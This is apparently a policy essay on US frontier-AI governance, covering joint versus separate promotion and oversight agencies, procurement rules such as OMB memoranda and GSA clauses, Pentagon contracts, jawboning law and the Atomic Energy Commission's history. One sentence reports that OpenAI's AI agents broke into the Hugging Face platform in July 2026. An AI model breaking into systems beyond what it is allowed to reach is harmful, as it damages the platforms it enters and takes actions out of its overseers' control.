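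Under its charter, the Force is also supposed to prevent "regulatory capture". But the officials responsible for noticing if companies have too much influence over regulation also have to keep those companies ahead.

### Expertise and access

A joint body might also know more, because people who fund or use AI models every day learn things that an outside inspector could miss, such as which inconvenient safeguards staff switch off. Companies may also be more open with officials who can help them. Under President Biden, the leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Vice President JD Vance has since praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

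Two agencies can share much of this expertise if they exchange staff and give each other access to test results. Breyer's proposed career path, which would move civil servants between agencies, is one way to exchange staff. The British and American AI safety institutes agreed to share information, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Two departments of the same government should be able to reach a similar agreement.

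A shortage of specialists is a more serious problem. If a government can hire only a few dozen people who know how to test frontier models, dividing them between two agencies could leave neither with enough to do the job. This is a reason to keep the testers together, but they could still work outside the departments that promote or buy AI and test models for them.

Access is harder to share because it depends on why companies cooperate. If cooperation is voluntary, a separate body with nothing to offer companies may learn less than one that can help them win contracts, though the separate body may risk less by publishing an unwelcome result. A law requiring companies to provide access would largely remove the joint body's advantage, so this argument is strongest where no such law exists, as in the United States.

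### Coordination and responsibility

Suppose an overseer orders a model out of service after finding that criminals can trick it into attacking computer networks, while the Pentagon is using the same model to defend its own networks. Good communication would inform each side of the other's problem but wouldn't settle which problem mattered more.

Somebody has to make that decision, but it could be an official more senior than the head of a joint agency, who receives a separate written recommendation from each side. That official would face the same conflict, as Biber warns, but would at least see the case for caution as its supporters made it. In a joint agency, the safety staff might give way before the disagreement reached anyone senior.

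Housing AI promotion and testing in the same department, as the US does at Commerce, doesn't guarantee good coordination. A White House official cited coordination problems with the department as a reason to move the testing centre's leaders closer to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

A single chief also makes it clearer whom to blame. Breyer defended his central group against the charge of elitism on these grounds, writing that "to facilitate the assignment of responsibility is to empower the public". That seems right for overall policy. If one official controls both promotion and oversight, neither department can blame the other when AI develops too slowly or too dangerously. For individual decisions, the work of Dewatripont and his co-authors counts against a single chief, because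 voters would know whom to blame but not whether the official had been careless.

A body close to the president has political weight, the one advantage that better communication can't provide. A separate agency may write excellent reports that nobody in power reads. A patron in the White House could make a real difference to a centre as small as CAISSI, though its supporters have other ways to strengthen it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and Congress could provide both.

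Influence that comes from a president lasts only as long as the president stays interested, and it can make others suspicious. Zubler points out that many in Congress saw the budget office, the home of Breyer's model, as the president's political tool, which may have worsened the distrust Breyer wanted to cure. He hoped a staff of nonpolitical experts would overcome this.

### An international agency with two jobs

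The argument for joint roles is stronger between countries, because no world government can order a country to accept inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers countries help with nuclear technology in return. Its statute says it must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and must ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. The agency sets safeguards standards, inspects facilities, promotes research and helps countries share the benefits of nuclear technology. Belfield counts 178 of the United Nations' 193 member states among its members.

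Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same double mandate. It would set standards for frontier AI, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help members gain skills and computing power. This help might attract countries that would never join a body that only restricted them. Belfield expects the agency to develop gradually, as the IAEA did. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

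Critics of the idea say that governments don't agree on how dangerous frontier AI is, and Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence. Critics also say that inspectors can't track software as they track uranium, and he replies that training new models takes huge and visible data centres. That reply depends on his assumption that progress will continue to require ever more computing power, and he accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if it didn't. The critics' third objection is that the IAEA has itself failed, but Belfield says that most assessments of it are favourable.

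Belfield's agency would also face a worse conflict than the IAEA, on which it is modeled. The promise in the IAEA's statute concerns military use, so the IAEA can help a country build a power station while forbidding it to build a bomb. Belfield's agency would promote frontier AI while ensuring that nobody developed or deployed it unsafely, so it would sometimes have to object to the same models whose benefits it was supposed to spread. This would put it much closer to the position of the old Atomic Energy Commission.

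The bargain doesn't depend entirely on having both jobs in one agency, either. The strongest incentive in Belfield's plan is access to advanced chips, which would come from a separate agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency would certify countries that regulated frontier AI properly, and members of the agreement would refuse to sell advanced chips to any country without certification.

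Belfield suggests a similar bargain within countries, in which companies would have to accept oversight before they could get enough chips to train a frontier model. A government could run this through two agencies, with one assessing the company and the other controlling its access to chips. The second would need to be legally bound by the first's findings; otherwise it could keep supplying a company that had failed its assessment.

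## The case for governing AI through what the government buys

A government that doesn't control a company's supply of chips can still bargain with it over safety, because it can refuse to buy the company's models. On this view, being a customer gives the government a way to oversee AI companies without a new law.

The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* applies this argument to armed forces. Lawyers who review a weapon decide whether a military may use it, but a buyer can influence how the maker designs it.

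### How a purchase carries a rule

Suppose an agency wants a model to help decide disability claims. It can limit the bidding to companies that hand over their safety tests, and try each model on old claims before choosing one. The contract can require the company to let the agency's staff keep testing the model and to report faults, and can make payment depend on both. If the company breaks these terms, the agency can suspend the model or end the contract. In serious cases, the government can bar the company from future bids.

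The law favors the government in such disputes. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that under an ordinary federal contract the government can demand changes or end the deal for its own convenience, while a contractor that objects must usually keep working and seek money later. A contract is therefore a fairly good way for a government to make a company test its model, but a poor way for a company to stop a government from misusing the model, because the misuse will already have happened by the time a court rules.

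The government's ability to govern AI through purchasing also depends on how it buys. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. An agency that wants unusual safety terms has to add them to the contract.

### The rules for civilian agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Neither covers national security systems.

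OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its likely effects before using it, and to stop any use that doesn't meet the minimum standards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The checks therefore depend on how an agency uses a model. They don't apply if the agency only uses it to summarise meetings, even if the same model could help a criminal attack a power grid.

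Each agency's chief AI officer oversees these checks and can waive them, for instance when a check would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary. But the same officer is also supposed to promote AI adoption, so the dual mandate also exists on a small scale within every agency.

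OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, sets rules for how agencies buy AI. Agencies must test products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and contracts must let them continue testing afterwards. Independent evaluations must use the agency's own data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see, so that it can't train its model to pass. OMB also encourages agencies to make vendors restore the previous version of a product if a new one performs badly. A safety regulator would want most of these powers. But each agency decides what to test for, and the memorandum protects its right to share the results inside the government but not outside it.

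OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, December 2025) added rules for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply their acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract for default.

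M-26-04 requires little information about dangerous abilities, although a vendor's summary may mention them. Hickok (2026) also criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Still, it shows how much a buyer can demand. A law requiring every chatbot to be ideologically neutral would face an obvious First Amendment challenge, but the government has much more freedom to choose what it buys.

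### One clause for every agency

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole government. In August 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its main catalogue, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Officials emphasised lower prices, wide adoption and freedom from ideological bias. But a central deal could also set the same safety terms for every agency that used it.

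A GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 lets the government run automated tests of a language model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and suspend its use at any time. The clause overrides a company's own commercial terms. Contractors must give notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. They must also provide reasonable means for human oversight and a record of the steps the system takes, as MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports.

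This is the civilian rule that comes closest to frontier safety oversight. But it allows the government to test without requiring it to, and it mainly protects government data. Contractors must report a security incident within 72 hours if it may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. They wouldn't have to file a report under that rule if the same model helped a stranger attack a hospital.

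### The Pentagon's agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. It was an "other transaction", a type of deal outside the main federal purchasing rules, in which the two sides largely negotiate the safeguards and dispute procedure themselves.

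In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Tillipman explains that, in practice, suppliers would have to drop any restriction that went beyond the law.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Early reports named seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) listed eight, including Oracle. Some had active contracts and others had yet to sign formal ones. Michael said that guardrails were "negotiable" with each company.

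Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with one company's agreement, that the agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights. These terms limit how the military uses a model. The public knows much less about which tests a model must pass before it reaches a classified network.

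### Whom the terms bind

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate, partly because a contract binds only those who sign it. A company that never sells to the government can ignore the government's terms, and one that does can stop selling if meeting those terms would cost more than the business is worth.

The usual reply is that government standards spread. Felt and Pan want federal agencies to use AI in ways that set standards for states and private companies. This seems more likely for some contract terms than for others. If an agency makes a company test its underlying model for help with cyberattacks, the results are useful to every customer of products built on that model. But a company can easily turn on extra monitoring for federal users only. The government also gives up some of this influence when it orders its own version of a product.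 The Pentagon was already deploying "military-tuned" models by September 2026, according to Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Many agencies buy a model through a reseller or as part of another company's software, without dealing with the developer. OMB accepts that what they can learn then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The military uses Claude partly through Maven, a platform built by the software company Palantir, so Palantir's private agreement with Anthropic may matter as much as anything the Pentagon signed.

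### Secret and short-lived terms

The public can read the civilian rules, but military terms are harder to find. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept had to sue to get. OpenAI published parts of its 2026 agreement, but Tillipman points out that outsiders can't tell whether its limits are enforceable without the full text. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a social media post to announce new wording on surveillance.

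Even the officials responsible can be hard to identify. In November 2026 the Pentagon's renamed AI office listed only two leaders on its website, and spokespeople wouldn't confirm who ran Maven, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some details of military systems secret, but it could still publish its standard safety terms, as GSA does.

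Purchasing rules also change quickly. The two memoranda of April 2025 replaced ones that President Biden's budget office had issued in 2024, and M-26-04 expires after two years unless OMB extends it. GSA went through three versions of its clause between March and September 2026. Supporters can answer that this speed is an advantage because AI also changes quickly. Even a good statute would need documents like the OMB memoranda. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls them "intermediate instruments", needed to turn broad principles into working procedures.

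But a president can add a safety term within a month and remove it just as quickly. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president. It also notes that Congress already regulates military purchasing in detail. Congress could therefore put a few essential terms into law, such as a right to test before deployment, and leave the rest to officials.

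### When the buyer depends on the seller

A threat to stop buying works only if the buyer can manage without the product. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told every agency to stop using its products immediately. Yet the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

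More than six months later, the department was still preparing to move the last of its classified work to other suppliers. Litigation may explain some of the delay. Even so, a buyer that takes this long to drop a supplier it has publicly condemned will probably hesitate to suspend a model over one worrying test result.

Agencies can reduce their dependence on a single AI vendor. Michael said in May that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, and OMB tells civilian agencies to write contracts that let them move data and models to another vendor. An agency with a tested substitute could suspend an unsafe model without stopping its work.

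Having several suppliers gives the government more bargaining power, which improves safety only if the government wants safer products. The government can also use that power to insist on weaker safeguards. Altman told his staff he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

A government buyer also needs enough staff to use its contract rights, because an audit clause achieves very little if nobody has time to do the audit. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, an article on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that officials are gaining more power to waive requirements while buyouts, retirements and job cuts shrink the purchasing workforce. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, criticised a defence bill that would have rolled back requirements to test whether products do what contractors promise.

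### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

The Pentagon wanted an AI tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that Biddle (2026) describes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. In his January memo, Hegseth also told the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

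A military has reasonable grounds to want models that refuse less. Companies train commercial models to refuse questions about weapons, and a soldier may have a lawful and urgent need for the answer. And elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. But a safeguard that blocks such a question may also block a dangerous error, and a buyer can't tell from a low refusal rate which kind of refusal is gone. OpenAI says it keeps control of its technical safeguards, but as Tillipman notes, it isn't clear what would happen if they blocked a use that the contract allowed.

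GSA tried something similar for civilian agencies. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of a company's discretionary policies. Lawyers for contractors criticised both provisions, and GSA had removed them by June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA had invited public comment on its draft, so critics could object before the terms took effect, whereas the Pentagon negotiated its terms privately. But public comment isn't a neutral check, since Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) shows that the final clause also narrowed several duties on contractors, including when they must report incidents.

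### The contractor defence

A government that orders a product with fewer safeguards may also protect the seller from lawsuits. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after his helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward and water pressure held it shut.

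The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a supplier of military equipment isn't liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The majority reasoned that federal law protects the government from lawsuits over its own policy choices, including how to balance safety against military performance, and that contractors who had to pay for those choices would pass the cost on to the government. Justice William Brennan dissented, objecting that contractors had asked Congress for such a defence and Congress had not given them one.

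Whether the defence covers AI probably depends on how the government buys it. The majority gave the example of an official who orders a standard helicopter by its model number. The helicopter's hatch opens outward, but the government didn't choose that design, so there is no federal choice to protect. An agency that buys a standard chatbot from GSA's catalogue is in much the same position, so the company would have a weak defence.

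A custom military model is a harder case. A general request for few refusals seems too vague to be a precise specification. But if Pentagon engineers studied a particular safeguard, understood the danger of removing it, and approved a version without it, the company would have a much better argument if the removal later caused a death. It would still have to show that the model matched the approved design, which is difficult when a model can answer the same question in different ways. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the defence extends beyond military equipment.

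The duty to warn gives a company that wants this protection a reason to tell the government about known dangers. But it covers only what the company knows, so a company that has done little testing has less to disclose. A government could address this by requiring thorough testing in the contract.

The defence also complicates the administration's claim that existing liability law can deal with harm from AI. If the government chose the dangerous feature, the company might escape liability because of that choice and the government might be immune, which could leave an injured person with nobody to sue.

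## The case for limiting the government's own power over AI companies

The powers that let a government insist on safer models also let it punish a company that has annoyed it. Some critics of the combined roles consider this the main danger. Whatever its agencies are called, a state that buys from, finances, licenses and prosecutes companies can reward those that are loyal and hurt those that criticize it.

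Officials can often get what they want just by hinting at these powers. *Jawboning* means informally pressing a company to do something that officials can't, or would rather not, order. Critics accused President John F. Kennedy of it in the early 1960s, as Lakier recounts in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026). He threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to make them keep to an agreement not to raise prices. He could make these threats because the government bought steel and enforced competition law.

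### Why companies give in

Suppose an official asks an AI company to stop its chatbot from criticising a government policy, and agreeing would cost the company $10 million because customers would leave. The official has influence over a contract that earns the company $50 million. If the company thinks refusing carries a 10% chance of losing the contract, its expected loss from refusing is $5 million. That is less than the cost of agreeing, so it refuses.

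Now suppose the official can also influence an export decision worth $400 million to the company. If the chance of losing both is still 10%, the expected loss from refusing is $45 million, so the company gives in. The official has more ways to hurt the company, even though the request is no more reasonable than before.

These figures are invented, but they show why known cases of retaliation are a poor measure of coercion. If the threat works, the chatbot stops saying what the government objected to, the company keeps its contract, and there is no retaliation to count. This also makes it hard to test claims that coercion is common.

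One official can easily hold several such powers. In June 2026 Trump put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in charge of export controls on two Anthropic models. Lutnick had already discussed how the government might take shares in AI companies, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. The talks were at an early stage, and there is no evidence that he linked the stakes to the export controls. But any company that discussed a stake with him would have known about his other powers.

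### The Cato Institute's complaint

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied this argument to AI after Emil Michael threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. Michael defended the idea by citing past limits on exporting encryption, and named Justice Department enforcement as another tool, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). He promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

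Cato objects that nobody has defined what counts as a company's failure to cooperate or what makes a model too dangerous to sell. It says the executive can act without meeting a fixed threshold, publishing its reasons or hearing an appeal. The June order was a private letter, and some of its details were still secret when ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* discussed it days later.

Cato also doubts that the industry's "voluntary" commitments are voluntary, since companies may agree to them for fear of unspecified penalties. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) similarly describes the government's voluntary reviews of new models as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

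The White House accord is a weaker example. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* calls it pure self-regulation, and companies may have been glad to sign it. Michael's remarks also came three weeks after they signed, although the June export controls had already shown what the government could do.

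Cato is more worried that officials could use safety powers to control opinion. It notes that the FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The FTC also intends to act against AI companies over ideological bias in their models that it considers deceptive. A future president could therefore call a model dangerous when the real complaint was that it seemed "too woke" or spread misinformation.

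Anthropic has sued the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge found that the designation was probably unlawful retaliation. Cato therefore goes too far when it says that companies can't go to court if the government doesn't publish its reasons. Export controls are harder to challenge, though, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action.

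The administration offered a partial answer on 4 November, when Michael said that the Super Intelligence Force would soon publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He warned that without a framework the public trusted, "535 legislators" might write a law that killed the industry. Companies could learn their obligations from such a list, but Cato also wants to know what the government may not do, which only Congress can settle in law.

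### Safety advocates who want a different power

Some people who want the government to have more power to stop dangerous models still object to how it acted in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that private companies shouldn't decide what risks society bears, and that a licensing regime might be necessary. But it calls the regime the administration created "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Officials acted after the model's release, with no formal test or agreed threshold, under a law Congress wrote for another purpose. Because they were already in a dispute with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether safety was the real reason.

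Cato fears that the government already has too much power over AI companies, whereas Transformer would give it a new statutory power to block models. Both think a company should be able to find out in advance what would get its model banned.

Some in the industry came to a similar view. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. These executives have an obvious interest in weak rules, but companies also need to know what the rules are when they plan a release.

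### Persuasion and coercion

American law already forbids some jawboning. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who headed New York's regulator of insurers and banks, found that an insurance policy promoted by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, illegally covered intentional crimes. She widened her investigation to the NRA's other insurance programmes.

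The NRA alleged that in February 2018 Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, told executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in unrelated offences if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties with such groups. Lloyd's and two other companies admitted breaking insurance law, paid multimillion-dollar fines and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance, even where it was lawful.

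The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it. She may not try to punish or silence someone's speech through conduct that a company could reasonably take, in context, as a threat to use official power against it. Courts consider her authority, what she said and how the company reacted. The allegations described a violation whether Lloyd's heard a threat or an offer, and even though the insurance programmes were illegal.

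At that stage the Court had to take the NRA's account as true. The ABA Journal reported that Vullo's lawyer called the allegations about the Lloyd's meetings false and said Vullo had enforced the law against admitted violations.

The *Vullo* test fits some threats against AI companies well. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general pressed several companies over how their chatbots ranked President Trump. Lakier told Platformer in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that the attorney general's power to enforce consumer law didn't entitle him to threaten companies with it to change what their products say about the president.

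But the test protects only speech, so *Vullo* would probably not apply if an official threatened export controls to make a company fix a security flaw or cut its prices, however unfair the threat. A company punished for its own public statements may do better to claim retaliation, which depends on the official's motive. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson suggested in a separate opinion that such a claim might have suited the NRA's case too, according to NetChoice, a technology trade group.

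Lakier reads *Vullo* as a categorical rule that officials may never use threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat and whether or not it works. Several lower courts had previously required pressure strong enough to overwhelm the company. She accepts that those courts may not see the decision as such a large change. She also thinks some official pressure is healthy, because it can make powerful technology companies respond to public concerns.

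A plaintiff who wins on the principle may still get no compensation. When *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* went back to the appeals court, the judges found Vullo immune because the law hadn't clearly forbidden her conduct at the time. Many other cases fail because the pressure is hidden. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to delete their posts. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't sue because the link between the pressure and the deletions wasn't clear enough. FIRE, a free-speech group, points out that usually only the government and the platform know what they said to each other.

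In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act to deal with both problems. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, the bill would let people sue federal officials who coerce or try to coerce AI providers over lawful speech, and it would set up a system for disclosing official contacts with providers about what their users say. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) notes that Cruz and Wyden can each point to abuses by the other party's administration. But the bill, like *Vullo*, wouldn't cover a threat unrelated to speech.

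### Writing the limits into law

Supporters of tighter limits would therefore restrict the powers themselves. Before ordering a company to withdraw a model, an official would have to find that it meets a test set in statute, for example that it can carry out a serious cyberattack and that outsiders can easily get past its safeguards. The official would have to publish reasons, with dangerous details in a sealed annex. The company could challenge the order in court, and the same finding would apply to any rival's model with the same fault. As Calvert (2026) argues about censorship in *The JAWBONE Act*, formal restrictions have the advantage that the public can see them and courts can review them promptly.

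Equal treatment is the hardest of these to guarantee. An agency can't investigate every company at once, and publishing its reason for investigating one doesn't explain why it left another alone. Some executives' personal access to the president makes equal treatment even harder. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk spoke to Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it, according to people cited in the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. They may have been right about the plan, but smaller companies don't have the same access.

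Supporters of limits also want agencies to stop attaching discretionary conditions to contracts. GSA's published clause would largely meet that standard, since every bidder can read it, but guardrails that the Pentagon negotiates privately with each company would not. The rule that models must be ideologically neutral might not meet it either, because an official has to decide what counts as neutral. This position conflicts directly with the case for governing AI through purchasing, which rests partly on officials' ability to adapt contracts quickly.

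The military would be the most reluctant to accept fixed terms. *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* (Grossi, 2026) calls the designation of Anthropic "punishment for protected speech". The Pentagon says Anthropic's terms infringed on the military's authority (The Straits Times, *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*). A rule against discretionary conditions would still let the Pentagon buy from someone else, as it has every right to do, but it would have to justify separately any attempt to stop other customers from dealing with the company.

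### Can a limited government act in time?

The main objection is that a new danger may emerge before a law can address it. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, says model generations are weeks apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). If Congress lists the dangers it knows about and a new model has a different one, officials might be unable to stop it from spreading. Agencies that must gather solid evidence before making a rule can also wait so long that the industry becomes strong enough to resist regulation.

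Wu (2011) makes a general version of this objection in *Agency Threats*. He argues that informal threats can be better than law when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, as they are after the invention of a new technology, but that threats are much harder to justify in settled industries. His argument seems to apply well to frontier AI.

Brito (2014) replies to Wu that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid review and other checks on their power. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking. Its argument is a reason to distrust hurried rules, but also a reason not to write detailed AI thresholds into a statute that Congress may take years to amend.

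A better answer is to put an emergency power in the statute. An official could suspend any model for, say, 14 days after signing a finding of serious danger, including one Congress hadn't foreseen. The order would lapse unless a judge extended it. Officials could then act the day they learned of a problem, but would have to defend the decision within two weeks.

This would not remove the risk of abuse. Two weeks off the market could badly hurt a company even if it later won, so the law might need to compensate companies for orders made in bad faith. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. But the arrangement meets most of Wu's concern, because officials need speed in an emergency, and they can have it without secrecy or unlimited time.

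Robinson's remark supports this kind of law. He called the White House accord "no substitute for hard law" because it leaves companies so much freedom. A clear statute would restrict companies as well as officials.

### Where this view parts from separation

Separating the roles would reduce some coercion. In the chatbot example, if an agency that the official couldn't influence made the export decision, the company's expected loss would fall back to $5 million, so it could refuse. A narrow mission also makes abuse easier to spot, since an agency responsible only for safety has no legitimate reason to ask about a chatbot's politics.

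But a separate agency can also bully companies. Vullo was a specialist regulator who bought nothing from Lloyd's, and her alleged threat relied only on her power to investigate and fine insurers. Sperry (2026) argues in *Censorship-by-Proxy* that the Trump administration promised to end federal censorship and then redirected the pressure through the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. An AI safety agency with its own head and budget would need the same legal limits, and perhaps stricter ones if it were also harder for elected politicians to control.

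Limits on the government's power over AI companies restrain it from treating them too harshly, but do little to stop it from being too lenient. A company can challenge an order to withdraw its model. But when officials quietly decide not to examine a model that the army depends on, there is no order to publish and usually nobody can sue.

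## Nuclear power: what followed when regulator and promoter were split

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power for twenty years, until Congress divided it in 1974. The main charge against it was that it was quietly lenient. If separation makes oversight stronger, the agency that took over regulation should have regulated better than the AEC did.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) is the fullest short account of both agencies. Walker and Wellock wrote it as staff historians at the new regulator, which may have made it easier to criticize the AEC, though they defend it on several points.

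### One commission with three jobs

Congress created the AEC in 1946, when its main concern was controlling atomic weapons. That year's Atomic Energy Act gave the government a virtual monopoly on the technology and barred private companies from using it commercially, so there was no nuclear industry to regulate.

A second Act, in 1954, opened nuclear technology to business. Few people thought America urgently needed nuclear electricity, but officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first, and Commissioner Thomas Murray had warned of a "nuclear power race". The Act directed the AEC both to encourage private companies to develop nuclear power and to protect the public from radiation, while the AEC continued to make nuclear weapons.

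The AEC was also the industry's supplier and backer. The government still owned the nuclear fuel and lent it to companies. Under a programme announced in January 1955, the AEC offered to waive its fuel charges for seven years, do research for companies in its own laboratories and subsidise some of the companies' own research. A company in the programme therefore had to get its licence from an agency that was helping to pay for the reactor.

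AEC Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power at birth. Many in Congress were just as impatient. A bill requiring the AEC to build six pilot plants of its own failed narrowly in 1956, and after that the commissioners were under constant pressure to prove that private companies were making progress.

### A reactor near Detroit

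In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, a fast breeder, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

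The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. In August the commissioners approved construction three to one. The company had agreed to do more tests and would need a second licence to operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that they wouldn't ordinarily issue a permit on this basis, but said waiting "might delay a very important program".

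The oversight committee asked its staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress kept the roles together at first, and in 1957 it wrote the expert panel into law, made the panel's reports on licences public and required a hearing on every reactor application. Outsiders could now read the experts' doubts about a particular reactor, but the new rules didn't cover the AEC's own safety research.

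### The accident study and the cooling tests

That research included WASH-740, a 1957 study of the worst accident a large reactor might have. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. In the same year, Congress set up an insurance scheme that would cover $560 million per accident, about 8% of the estimated property damage. Reactors then grew larger, and a 1965 update raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

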